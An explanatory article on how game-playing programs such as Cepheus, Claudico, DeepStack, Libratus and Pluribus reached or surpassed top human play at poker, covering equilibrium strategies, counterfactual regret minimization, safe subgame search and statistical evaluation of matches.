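# Superhuman AI in Poker and Other Hidden-Information Games, and What It Predicts for Negotiation and Security

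## Hidden information, bluffing and how superhuman play is measured

Poker players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see, and good players sometimes bluff by betting on a weak hand as if it were strong. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of poker, and other programs have since beaten top humans at further games with hidden information. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, wrote in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) that their techniques could apply to other strategic interactions with hidden information, which they said is common in negotiation, cybersecurity and military applications. People disagree about how much a win at a game of bluffing predicts about any of these fields.

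The idea that poker resembles serious conflict is older than poker-playing programs. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Émile Borel and John von Neumann, whose work founded game theory, were looking for a mathematical rationale for bluffing. Von Neumann thought chess was a poor model of real life, which he said consists of "bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

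### The game

In heads-up no-limit hold'em, two players play a long series of hands and take turns as dealer. Before any cards are dealt, the dealer puts a small forced bet into the pot (the small blind) and the opponent puts in twice as much (the big blind). Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards are dealt face up (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each step. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (match it and add more). A player not facing a bet can check (stake nothing) or bet. "No-limit" means that a bet can be any size up to all of the player's chips. If nobody folds, both players show their cards after the river, and the pot goes to the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five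 public ones. In many research matches, both players' stacks are reset to 200 big blinds before every hand, so that each hand is an independent sample of the same game.

### What hidden information changes

In chess and go, both players see the whole position. A program can work out a good move from the current position alone, and a strong move stays strong however often a player uses it.

Neither is true of poker. Brown and Sandholm point out that the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. If a player never bluffs, every bet reveals a strong hand and opponents learn to fold, while a player who always bluffs will soon be called every time. The value of a bluff therefore depends on the player's overall betting pattern and can't be determined from the cards in a single hand.

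The other difficulty is that one part of the game cannot be solved separately from the rest. The right reply to a bet depends on the opponent's range, meaning all the hands the opponent might hold and the probability of each. The opponent's earlier actions are evidence about that range, but how much they reveal depends on what the opponent believed about the other player's cards, which in turn depends on that player's earlier actions. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls this recursive reasoning. The best play in one situation can therefore depend on what the players would have done in situations that never came up.

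Poker's size accounts for less of its difficulty for programs than one might expect. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points and go has about 10^170, and programs had already surpassed human experts at go.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A player who has to vary their play needs a mixed strategy, which is a rule that picks each action with a set probability, such as bluffing one time in three. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

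What an equilibrium is useful for depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, such as two people playing poker for each other's chips, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain from a sensible deal, and both may lose if the talks collapse.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will, on average, get at least the equilibrium result against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in full. This is because the opponent's own equilibrium strategy is by definition a best reply, so no other reply earns the opponent more, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In heads-up poker the equilibrium result is break-even. The two seats are not equal (Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer has the advantage in the simpler version with fixed bet sizes),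 but the players alternate between them, so the advantage cancels out. Because the guarantee only covers the average, an equilibrium player can still lose a hand or a week of hands.

Exploitability measures how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces an opponent who knows the strategy and plays the best reply to it. An exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

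With three or more players, or in a general-sum game, the guarantee no longer holds. Facebook AI illustrated the problem when it announced the six-player poker program Pluribus, using a game in which players choose places on a ring and each wants to be far from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium separately and takes their place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate target for learning in general-sum problems. Most negotiations are general-sum, so this limit matters for any forecast based on two-player poker.

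### A bluff, worked through

Suppose the last card is out and the pot holds 100 chips. One player, the bettor, knows whether they have the winning hand and can bet 100 or check. The other, the caller, can only call or fold, and has a middling hand that beats every bluff and loses to every genuine bet. Ferguson and Ferguson call this model Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*, and it describes some real last-round situations quite well.

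A call risks 100 chips to win 200, namely the pot and the bettor's 100. If a fraction q of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100.

Folding earns nothing. The caller is therefore indifferent when q is one third, which means one bluff for every two genuine bets.

For the bettor, a bluff wins the 100 in the pot if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff earns

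100(1 − c) − 100c = 100 − 200c,

and this is zero when c is one half. At equilibrium, then, a third of the bets are bluffs and the caller calls half the time. Each side's frequencies leave the other with nothing to gain by changing.

The table shows what happens when a player deviates, assuming the bettor holds the winning hand half the time. The bettor bets every winning hand, so bluffing with half of the losing hands gives the right proportion of bluffs. The figures are the bettor's average winnings per hand, in chips, treating the original 100 in the pot as belonging to neither player.

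| | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Bettor bluffs with half of losing hands | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bettor bluffs with every losing hand | 100 | 75 | 50 |

A caller who always folds can hold a bettor who never bluffs to 50 chips per hand. A caller who always calls can do the same to a bettor who bluffs with every losing hand. Both betting strategies have an exploitability of 25 chips per hand, while the balanced strategy has none. The bettor can also exploit the caller's mistakes. If the caller calls only 30% of the time, each bluff earns 40 chips on average, so the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. If the caller calls 70% of the time, each bluff loses 40 chips on average, so the bettor should stop bluffing and profit from the extra calls on winning hands.

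The balanced bettor in the middle row takes 75 whatever the caller does, and so gains nothing extra when the caller folds or calls too much. To profit from such a caller, the bettor has to leave the balanced strategy, which makes the bettor exploitable too. Equilibrium programs still win at real poker because people also make mistakes that lose chips even against a perfect opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls these value mistakes and distinguishes them from frequency mistakes, where a player takes a reasonable action too often or too rarely. An equilibrium opponent profits only from value mistakes. Rock-paper-scissors has no value mistakes, so someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player.

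The same logic applies to other bet sizes. If S is the bet as a fraction of the pot, the caller should call with probability 1/(1 + S) and the bettor should make S/(1 + S) bluffs per genuine bet, according to *Game Theory for Humans*, Hawrilenko's slides for a poker course at MIT. For a half-pot bet, the bettor should bluff once for every three genuine bets, and the caller should call two thirds of the time. Ferguson and Ferguson warn that in no-limit games, a bettor whose bet size varies with the strength of the hand gives away information to the caller.

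Their version with two rounds of betting shows why a single situation can't be solved on its own. Suppose the bettor holds the winning hand 40% of the time and every bet equals the pot. With one round, the bettor should bluff with a third of the losing hands. With two rounds, the bettor should bet five sixths of the losing hands in the first round and bet two fifths of those again in the second. The figure of two fifths is right only because five sixths of the losing hands reached the second round, which an analyst who sees only that round wouldn't know. If only a third of the losing hands had reached it, the bettor should bluff with all of them, even though the cards and the pot are the same.

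### Measuring strength

Poker players usually state their results in big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), which makes matches at different stakes comparable. Researchers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. A player who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100. Provost and colleagues estimate that strong professionals win around 5 bb/100, and Moravčík and colleagues give the same figure as the rate a professional should aim for.

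An edge of 5 bb/100 is a twentieth of a big blind per hand, in a game where a player can win or lose 200 big blinds in one hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) found in *AIVAT* that the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds in simulated matches with stacks of 100 big blinds. That is about 260 times the edge. The error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands, so it would take about 260,000 hands to tell a 5 bb/100 winner from a break-even player with 95% confidence, and about 29,000 hands if the edge were three times as large. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues judged the result to be only on the edge of statistical significance.

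AIVAT (the action-informed value assessment tool) removes much of the luck from the score. It needs a value function, which is a rough estimate of how good each situation is for a player. Whenever a card is dealt, AIVAT calculates how much the estimated value with that card differs from the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. If the river card raises a player's estimated value to 40 big blinds when the average river card would have left it at 10, AIVAT subtracts 30 from the player's score for the hand. It makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, since the experimenters know their probabilities. Finally, it averages the score over all the private hands with which the program might have acted as it did, weighted by their probability, rather than using only the hand it held. This is valid because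 the opponent could not see the program's cards and would have played the same way against any of those hands.

An inaccurate value function removes less noise but does not bias the expected score, because the experimenters know the true probabilities of the cards and of the program's actions, so the corrections still average out to zero. In Burch and colleagues' simulations of no-limit hold'em, the standard deviation fell from about 13 big blinds per hand to about 4, which cuts the number of hands needed roughly tenfold. Moravčík and colleagues used the more accurate value function from their program DeepStack, which reduced the standard deviation by 85% and let them draw conclusions from matches of 3,000 hands.

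The estimate is unbiased only if the experimenters choose the value function before they see the data. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against professionals. They tuned a value function on the same hands it was used to score, and got an analysis in which all fourteen players, Pluribus and thirteen humans, won by more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other tunings, they could make any player appear to have won, or lost, at overwhelming levels of statistical significance.

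They know of no published evaluation that broke the rule, and they consider the original Pluribus result correct, but it depends heavily on AIVAT. Pluribus lost 70 mbb/hand in raw chips (standard error 88) but won 48 mbb/hand after the AIVAT correction (standard error 25).

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Writers on game-playing programs use "superhuman" for at least three different achievements, and the evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

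The most modest claim is that a program can beat particular top players. A match with enough hands establishes this directly, but only for those opponents, under those rules, and with the time they had to look for weaknesses.

A stronger claim is that the program would beat any human. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "superhuman", which Facebook AI describes as defeating human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. No match can prove this claim outright. Researchers must infer it from results against the players who took part, and the inference is stronger when those players specialized in that form of poker, had money at stake and had weeks to adapt.

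The third meaning is being close to unexploitable, which doesn't depend on any comparison with humans. Bowling and colleagues distinguish beating top players from solving a game. They call a game essentially solved if an opponent who always plays the best reply to the program's strategy could play 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years and still not show with 95% confidence that the strategy is imperfect. For heads-up hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the threshold is an exploitability of about 1 mbb/hand, a fiftieth of a good professional's win rate.

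A program can win matches and still be highly exploitable. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested leading programs of the time, including the second- and third-placed entrants in that year's main computer poker competition, and found all of them more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Nobody can compute a strategy's exact exploitability in heads-up no-limit hold'em, because the game is too large to find the best reply. Researchers instead build an attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

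## How programs came to beat professionals at heads-up poker

The poker programs that beat professionals learned by playing against themselves, without human games to copy. Most used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a learning method from 2007. After each practice round, CFR calculates how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts play towards the better ones. Programs narrowly beat professionals at heads-up hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2008 and decisively beat them at the no-limit game in 2017. No-limit was hard mainly because it has far too many situations for any computer to run CFR on all of them.

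### Regret matching

CFR is built on a rule called regret matching. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain the rule with rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a round. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses a dollar to paper. Paper would have tied, which is a dollar better, and scissors would have won a dollar, which is two dollars better. The player's regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, which is one third for paper, two thirds for scissors and zero for rock.

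If the player then chooses scissors and the opponent chooses rock, rock would have been a dollar better than scissors and paper two dollars better. Adding these regrets to the earlier ones gives totals of 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next strategy is one sixth rock, one half paper and one third scissors. An action with a negative total gets no probability, and if no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

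This is a bad way to play against an alert opponent, because anyone who knows the rule can do the same sums, predict which action the player will lean towards, and counter it. In self-play, both sides are copies of the same program, so the losses have no consequences.

As the copies play on, their strategies keep swinging from round to round, but the average of each copy's strategies settles down. A player's average regret for an action is how much more per round that action would have earned than the player actually did, against everything the opponent played. Suppose the first player wins g per round on average, and neither player's average regret for any action exceeds a small amount ε. Then no fixed action would have earned the first player more than g + ε per round against the opponent's past play, which is equivalent on average to playing against the opponent's average strategy. By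 the same reasoning, the second player could not hold the first player's average strategy below g − ε. Each average strategy therefore has an exploitability of at most 2ε. With regret matching, ε shrinks towards zero at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The argument applies only when one player's gain is the other's loss. Neller and Lanctot note that in other games, regret matching leads to a correlated equilibrium, a looser kind in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal.

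### From one choice to a whole hand

A hand of poker involves several choices, so CFR keeps a separate table of regrets for each decision point. A decision point is defined by everything the player can see, namely their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Neller and Lanctot illustrate this with Kuhn poker, a game with three cards numbered 1 to 3 and only 12 decision points. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and can then pass or bet one more chip. Passing after a bet gives up the pot. If both pass or both bet, the higher card wins. A player who holds the 2 and faces a bet is at the same decision point whether the opponent has the 1 or the 3.

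In each round of self-play, CFR does the following:

1. At every decision point, it uses regret matching to turn the current totals into a strategy.
2. It calculates what each action there would earn if both players followed their current strategies afterwards.
3. It subtracts what the current strategy earns at that point, which gives the regret for each action.
4. It multiplies the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that point, and adds the result to the running total.

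The fourth step is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the probability of the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had set out to reach that point. If the step included that probability, a program that had stopped taking some action would learn nothing about the situations that follow it, and might never detect that the action had become a good one.

The first few rounds of Kuhn poker can be worked out by hand. Take the first player with the 1, the worst card. At the start, every choice is a coin flip. A bet wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls, for an average of −0.5. A pass averages −1.25, because half the time the opponent then bets, and half of those times the first player calls with a hopeless card. The coin-flip strategy earns the midpoint, −0.875, so the regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing. In the second round the first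 player therefore always bluffs. But the opponent has also learned from the first round, and now calls with the 2 as well as the 3. Every bluff loses two chips, while passing and then giving up would have lost one. This adds 1 to the total for passing. The totals are now 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, so in the third round the first player bluffs 37.5% of the time. (The weights from the fourth step are the same in both rounds and cancel out.)

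No one has told the program to bluff or when to do it. Over many rounds, the averages approach an equilibrium in which the opponent calls with the 2 one time in three. At that rate, bluffing with the 1 loses one chip on average, the same as giving up.

CFR can handle large games because it works separately at each decision point. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has 288 decision points but more than 10^86 complete strategies, each of which specifies an action at every decision point. Bowling and colleagues explain that CFR stores regrets only for the decision points, and that these regrets put an upper limit on the regret for any complete strategy. If they all shrink, so does the regret for the whole game.

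### Cepheus and the fixed-bet game

Researchers solved heads-up limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, before any other form of poker that people play competitively. It has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or about 10^13 after merging equivalent ones. In the 1990s two leading researchers, Koller and Pfeffer, wrote that nobody was likely ever to solve full-scale poker.

Programs beat professionals at this game well before anyone solved it. Polaris, from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost to professionals in 2007. An improved version played six of them in 2008, winning three matches, losing two and tying one. Its exploitability was 235 mbb/hand, several times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

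Bowling and colleagues, at the same university, announced their solution in January 2015 and named the program Cepheus. They used CFR+, a variant of CFR that never lets a total regret fall below zero. In ordinary CFR, an action that does badly for a long time builds up a large negative total and needs many good rounds before the program tries it again. With CFR+, the program tries the action again as soon as it would have helped. CFR+ also updates the whole game in every round, while most versions of CFR sample parts of it. In practice the current strategy converged without averaging, and the team discarded the average strategy because it was more exploitable.

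The tables would have filled 262 terabytes uncompressed, but the team compressed them to less than 11. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 cores each and completed 1,579 rounds. The result had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand, just under the threshold of 1 for an essentially solved game.

Cepheus's strategy matches some human beliefs about good play and contradicts others. It almost never opens by just calling, which players already thought was weak. But when the other player raises first, it plays on with a wider range of hands than most people do. After the announcement, the team let the public play against it online. Cepheus won 87 mbb/hand even against the best fifth of visitors who played at least 500 hands.

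### Claudico and the problem of rounding

No computer could visit every decision point in no-limit hold'em even once. Until 2016, researchers usually handled this with abstraction. They built a much smaller game that resembled poker, solved it with CFR, and used the solution in the real game. In the smaller game, similar hands shared one strategy and players could choose from only a few bet sizes. When an opponent in the real game bet some other amount, the program treated the bet as one of the allowed sizes.

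Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, played this way in its 2015 match against four of the world's top specialists at heads-up no-limit. Ganzfried, who helped build the program, describes it in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500 and the nearest sizes in the abstraction were zero and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as a check one time in six and as a quarter-pot bet the rest of the time.

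These errors grew as a hand went on. In one hand Claudico had put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, but because it had rounded down an opponent's raise, it played as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded an ace and a four of the same suit. Calling needed about a 25% chance of winning to be profitable, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against the opponent's actual cards. In another hand it folded strong cards after putting in three quarters of its chips, because it had treated a small raise as a call. Ganzfried argues that better rounding could not have removed the problem, since any abstraction small enough to solve leaves gaps between its bet sizes.

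The organizers had each hand played twice with the cards reversed to reduce the effect of luck, but the professionals' lead of 732,713 chips (9.16 bb/100) was still significant at only the 90% level, not at 95%. Carnegie Mellon's own announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the match a statistical tie. That description is generous, since three of the four humans finished ahead and the professionals' combined margin was nearly twice what a strong professional usually wins. Doug Polk, one of the four, rated Claudico as good but not top-notch.

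Polk did think that Claudico played the last betting round well. In that round it used a different method, computing a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand once the final card was out. This is a form of search, and later programs relied on it much more heavily.

### Searching without becoming exploitable

Claudico's search rested on an assumption that an opponent could exploit. Brown and Sandholm (2017) illustrate this with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. One player, the holder, sees how a coin lands and can either sell it or play it. Selling earns the holder 50 cents if the coin landed heads and costs 50 cents if it landed tails. If the holder plays the coin, the other player guesses how it landed, winning a dollar from the holder if the guess is right and losing a dollar if it is wrong.

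The guesser should say heads a quarter of the time. On average, the holder then earns 50 cents by playing a heads coin and loses 50 cents by playing a tails coin. Selling would bring the same amounts, so the holder breaks even overall. If the two sale prices are swapped, the guesser should say heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing stage is unchanged.

Suppose the guesser starts from a rough strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint. In it, the holder plays three quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits the dollar. Search is meant to improve the guesser's part of the blueprint.

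Unsafe search assumes that the holder follows the blueprint. Three fifths of the coins played would then be heads, so the guesser's best reply is to guess heads every time. A holder who realizes this will sell every heads coin and play every tails coin, winning a dollar each time they play.

In its calculation, safe search lets the holder opt out before the guess and take what they could have earned by playing that coin against the blueprint, which is nothing for heads and 50 cents for tails. Always saying heads is then no longer a good strategy for the guesser, because the holder would opt out with heads and play only tails. The guesser can always fall back on the blueprint, so the solution never leaves the holder better off than before. One version of safe search maximizes the holder's smallest loss compared with opting out, and has the guesser say heads five eighths of the time.

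The table shows how much the holder can earn per coin against each way of guessing.

| Guesser's strategy | Holder's best average result |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50 cents |
| Unsafe search (always heads) | 75 cents |
| Safe search (heads five eighths of the time) | 37.5 cents |
| Best possible (heads a quarter of the time) | 0 |

Unsafe search made the blueprint worse, while safe search improved it, though the result is still some way from optimal. In poker, the opponent's private hand takes the place of the coin, and the opt-out has a separate value for each hand the opponent might hold.

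### DeepStack

DeepStack, built mainly at the University of Alberta, computes its strategy during play instead of precomputing one for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it solves the current situation again, takes one action and discards the solution, a method Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving. Between actions, it keeps only its own range and a list of values, one for each hand the opponent might hold. These values serve the same purpose as the opt-out payoffs in the coin game. DeepStack can update both the range and the values without rounding the opponent's bet to one of a preset list of sizes, so it avoids Claudico's worst problem.

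DeepStack looks ahead only a few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the rest, because solving every situation through to the end of the hand would take too long. The network takes in both players' ranges, the public cards and the size of the pot, and produces a value for every possible hand, where a chess program would need only a single number for the position. The team trained it on randomly generated situations that they had already solved, 10 million from the turn and 1 million from the flop. The lookahead allows only a handful of bet sizes, so each calculation covers about 10 million decision points and takes less than five seconds on one consumer graphics card.

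In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played DeepStack online. It won 492 mbb/hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after the AIVAT correction for luck. Only 11 players finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack won 394 mbb/hand from those 11 and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

These margins are huge, most likely because the opposition was weak for this form of the game. The International Federation of Poker recruited the players, who only had to describe themselves as professionals, and only the top three won prize money. Brown and Sandholm, whose own program was a rival, object that the players were not specialists in heads-up no-limit. In an online question session, they added that DeepStack had no published win over any earlier program, and said its team had declined a match against one of theirs (Sandholm and Brown, 2017, *Science AMA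 Series*). DeepStack clearly beat experienced players, but the result doesn't show that it would have beaten the best, and the DeepStack paper claims only "expert-level" play.

### How Libratus works

Brown and Sandholm answered the objection about opponents with Libratus. They kept the precomputed blueprint, added safe search for the later part of each hand, and had the program fix its own weaknesses overnight.

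The blueprint comes from an abstraction that is detailed early in the hand and coarse later. It allows a limited set of bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot. In the first two betting rounds, every hand has its own strategy. In the third round, the abstraction sorts 55 million possible card combinations into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. According to Brown and Sandholm's paper *Libratus*, the abstraction cuts the game from 10^161 decision points to about 10^12.

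Libratus then solved the smaller game with a sampling version of CFR. In each practice hand, one player tried every action and updated its regrets, while the other played a single action drawn from its current strategy. They swapped roles after each hand. The program also skipped most actions that had built up very negative regrets, which made the computation about three times as fast.

Libratus follows the blueprint directly only in the first two rounds. It searches from the third round on, or earlier if no more betting is possible. The search considers each hand individually, without card groups. In the later rounds, Libratus uses the blueprint to estimate how much the opponent can expect to earn with each possible hand, and these estimates become the opt-out payoffs. In the calculation, the opponent receives a random hand and either takes the payoff for that hand or plays on in the more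 detailed game. Libratus looks for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off for playing on, whatever the hand.

Because the estimates are inexact, they give only approximate protection against exploitation. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the true value, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than the lowest achievable by changing only how the program plays that part of the game. Earlier methods avoided this error by using upper limits instead of estimates, but tended to produce overly cautious play.

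Libratus also takes account of what the opponent has already given up. A two and a seven of different suits is the worst starting hand, and a sensible player folds it at once. An opponent who still holds it in the third round has already given up some expected winnings by not folding. Libratus can let such a hand do slightly better from there, as long as playing it remains a mistake overall, which lets it defend better against the hands that opponents are likely to have. In the coin game, the same method would count the 50 cents that the holder gives up by not selling a heads coin.

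When the opponent bets an amount that isn't in the current calculation, Libratus solves the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving because each new solution sits inside the previous one. The opt-out payoff is then what the opponent could have earned with the best bet already in the calculation, so an unusual bet size should gain the opponent nothing. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so the humans kept facing amounts they had not studied.

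Libratus used unsafe search when a hand first reached the third round, because unsafe search often works well and needs less preparation. Every later search in the hand was safe.

Brown and Sandholm tested both kinds of search on three smaller poker games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Safe search cut exploitability by more than three quarters in all three. Unsafe search lowered it even further in one game, from 91 to 6 mbb/hand, but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. In a separate test, the opponent could use a bet size missing from the abstraction. Exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand when the program rounded the bet and 119 when it used nested safe search. In the full game, Libratus beat the best earlier program by 63 mbb/hand, while its blueprint alone had failed to beat that program.

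The last component, the self-improver, dealt with the first betting round, where Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets. After each day's play, it looked for bet sizes that the humans used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It picked three, computed strategies for them overnight on a supercomputer, and added the strategies that were ready by morning. It made little attempt to exploit the humans' mistakes, because doing so would have made Libratus easier to exploit.

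### The match of January 2017

Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou at a casino in Pittsburgh from 11 to 30 January 2017. All four specialized in heads-up no-limit, and Brown and Sandholm place them in the world's top ten. Les and Kim had also played Claudico. The four shared a prize pool of $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split the other $120,000 according to how much better each did against Libratus than the lowest scorer. This gave them a reason to play well, although none could lose their own money.

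The professionals also had time to look for weaknesses, playing 10 or 11 hours a day and comparing notes in the evenings (Overly, 2017, *Artificial intelligence takes on the poker pros, and wins*). At one point they found that odd bet sizes seemed to confuse Libratus, but the weakness was gone within a day or two. Sandholm said they also became more aggressive early in the hand, presumably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*). By agreement, Libratus ignored how long the professionals took to act, though they were free to use its timing.

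After 120,000 hands over 20 days, Libratus was 1,766,250 chips ahead. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (147 mbb/hand), about three times a strong professional's usual win rate. All four humans lost. Kim lost the least, less than 86,000 chips, according to TribLive's *No bluff supercomputer outwits humans in poker rematch*.

If the hands were independent, the probability of a result this extreme between equal players would be 0.0002. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that the hands were not fully independent, since both sides adapted during the match. This is a small concern, because the true p-value would have to be more than 200 times larger for the result not to be significant at the usual 5% level. The match is strong evidence that Libratus was better than these four players under these conditions.

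The match result is much weaker evidence that the nightly repairs mattered. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports that Libratus led by 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands. It therefore won about 93 mbb/hand up to then and about 185 for the rest of the match, which fits Chou's remark at the time that the program was improving every day. But the p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand for the whole match, and roughly 80 for the difference between its two parts. The apparent improvement is only a little larger than that, so luck could easily explain it, as could tired or discouraged opponents.

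A version of Libratus named Lengpudashi won again that April. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017) reports that it beat six Chinese players by 792,327 chips over 36,000 hands in Hainan. The exhibition lasted five days, so the humans had much less time to adapt.

### What it cost to compute

Libratus used about 25 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Brown and Sandholm used about 13 million of these for experiments and evaluation. The blueprint took about 6 million, and search and self-improvement took about 3 million each. During the match, Libratus ran on about 600 of the 846 machines in the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's Bridges computer, with 50 working on each game in progress.

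Cepheus needed 900 core-years, or about 8 million core hours, while Claudico took a little over one million, according to Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Claudico*. Strong play did not always require a supercomputer during a match. DeepStack used a single graphics card, though its developers had to solve millions of practice situations beforehand.

### Specialist programs since Libratus

Researchers used to compare programs at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ended in 2018. Provost and colleagues explain that the competition's strict limits on computing no longer suited programs that search during play. The last champion at heads-up no-limit was Slumbot, an abstraction-based program that works out its strategy in advance. In 2021 its creator, Eric Jackson, began letting anyone test a program against it.

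In 2022 GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 (margin of error 4.1) over 150,000 hands. The program belongs to GTO Wizard, where Provost and colleagues work, a company that sells study tools to poker players. Like DeepStack, it combines neural networks with equilibrium calculations during play. It trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play and can handle different stack sizes, tournaments and games with more than two players. Based on its win over Slumbot, its developers call it the strongest program at no-limit hold'em.

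The margin is larger than the 14.7 bb/100 Libratus won from the professionals, but a win rate depends on the opponent's mistakes as much as on the winner's skill, so the two figures can't be compared. Slumbot can follow only the bet sizes in its abstraction, which leaves it open to the kind of trouble Claudico had. GTO Wizard AI's large win over Slumbot shows that it is well ahead of the older type of program, but is weaker evidence of how it would do against Libratus or a human specialist with weeks to prepare.

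Matches that could settle the second point have become hard to arrange. Provost and colleagues say that a meaningful result takes several weeks of play, and that organizers would have to pay top professionals about as much as they could earn in high-stakes games over that time.

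## From heads-up poker to other games with hidden information

Heads-up poker suits computers. With two players, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. A hand lasts at most four betting rounds, and each player's hidden cards are one of only 1,326 possible pairs. Programs have since beaten top humans at games without these advantages, and some of the newest cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

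### Six-player poker

Equilibrium play does not guarantee a good result against several opponents. So when Brown and Sandholm (2019) moved on to six-player no-limit hold'em in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, they aimed to build a program that would consistently beat elite professionals, whether or not its strategy was close to an equilibrium.

The six-player poker program Pluribus combines a blueprint with search, as Libratus did. But Libratus searched only when it could calculate to the end of the hand, which takes too long with six players. Pluribus looks a limited distance ahead and estimates what happens after that.

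Such estimates are harder to make than in chess. Suppose one player secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors, and the other then chooses without seeing it. A program that plays first and looks one move ahead needs a value for each of its three choices. If it assumes the opponent will reply with the equilibrium mix, choosing each option a third of the time, every choice is worth zero. Always choosing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, but a real opponent would notice the pattern and always choose paper.

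DeepStack avoided this mistake with estimates that depend on both players' ranges, but these take a lot of computation, and more with each extra player. Pluribus uses a method that needs less computation. Where its calculation stops, it lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand, which are the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. In rock-paper-scissors, this would be like letting the opponent switch to a strategy that favours paper. Always choosing rock would then score poorly, so the program would settle on a more even mix. Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't reveal the one it has.

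Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands against one copy over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won this match by 48 mbb/hand after the AIVAT correction. In the second, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson had won six World Series of Poker events. Pluribus won by 32 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not collude, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are.

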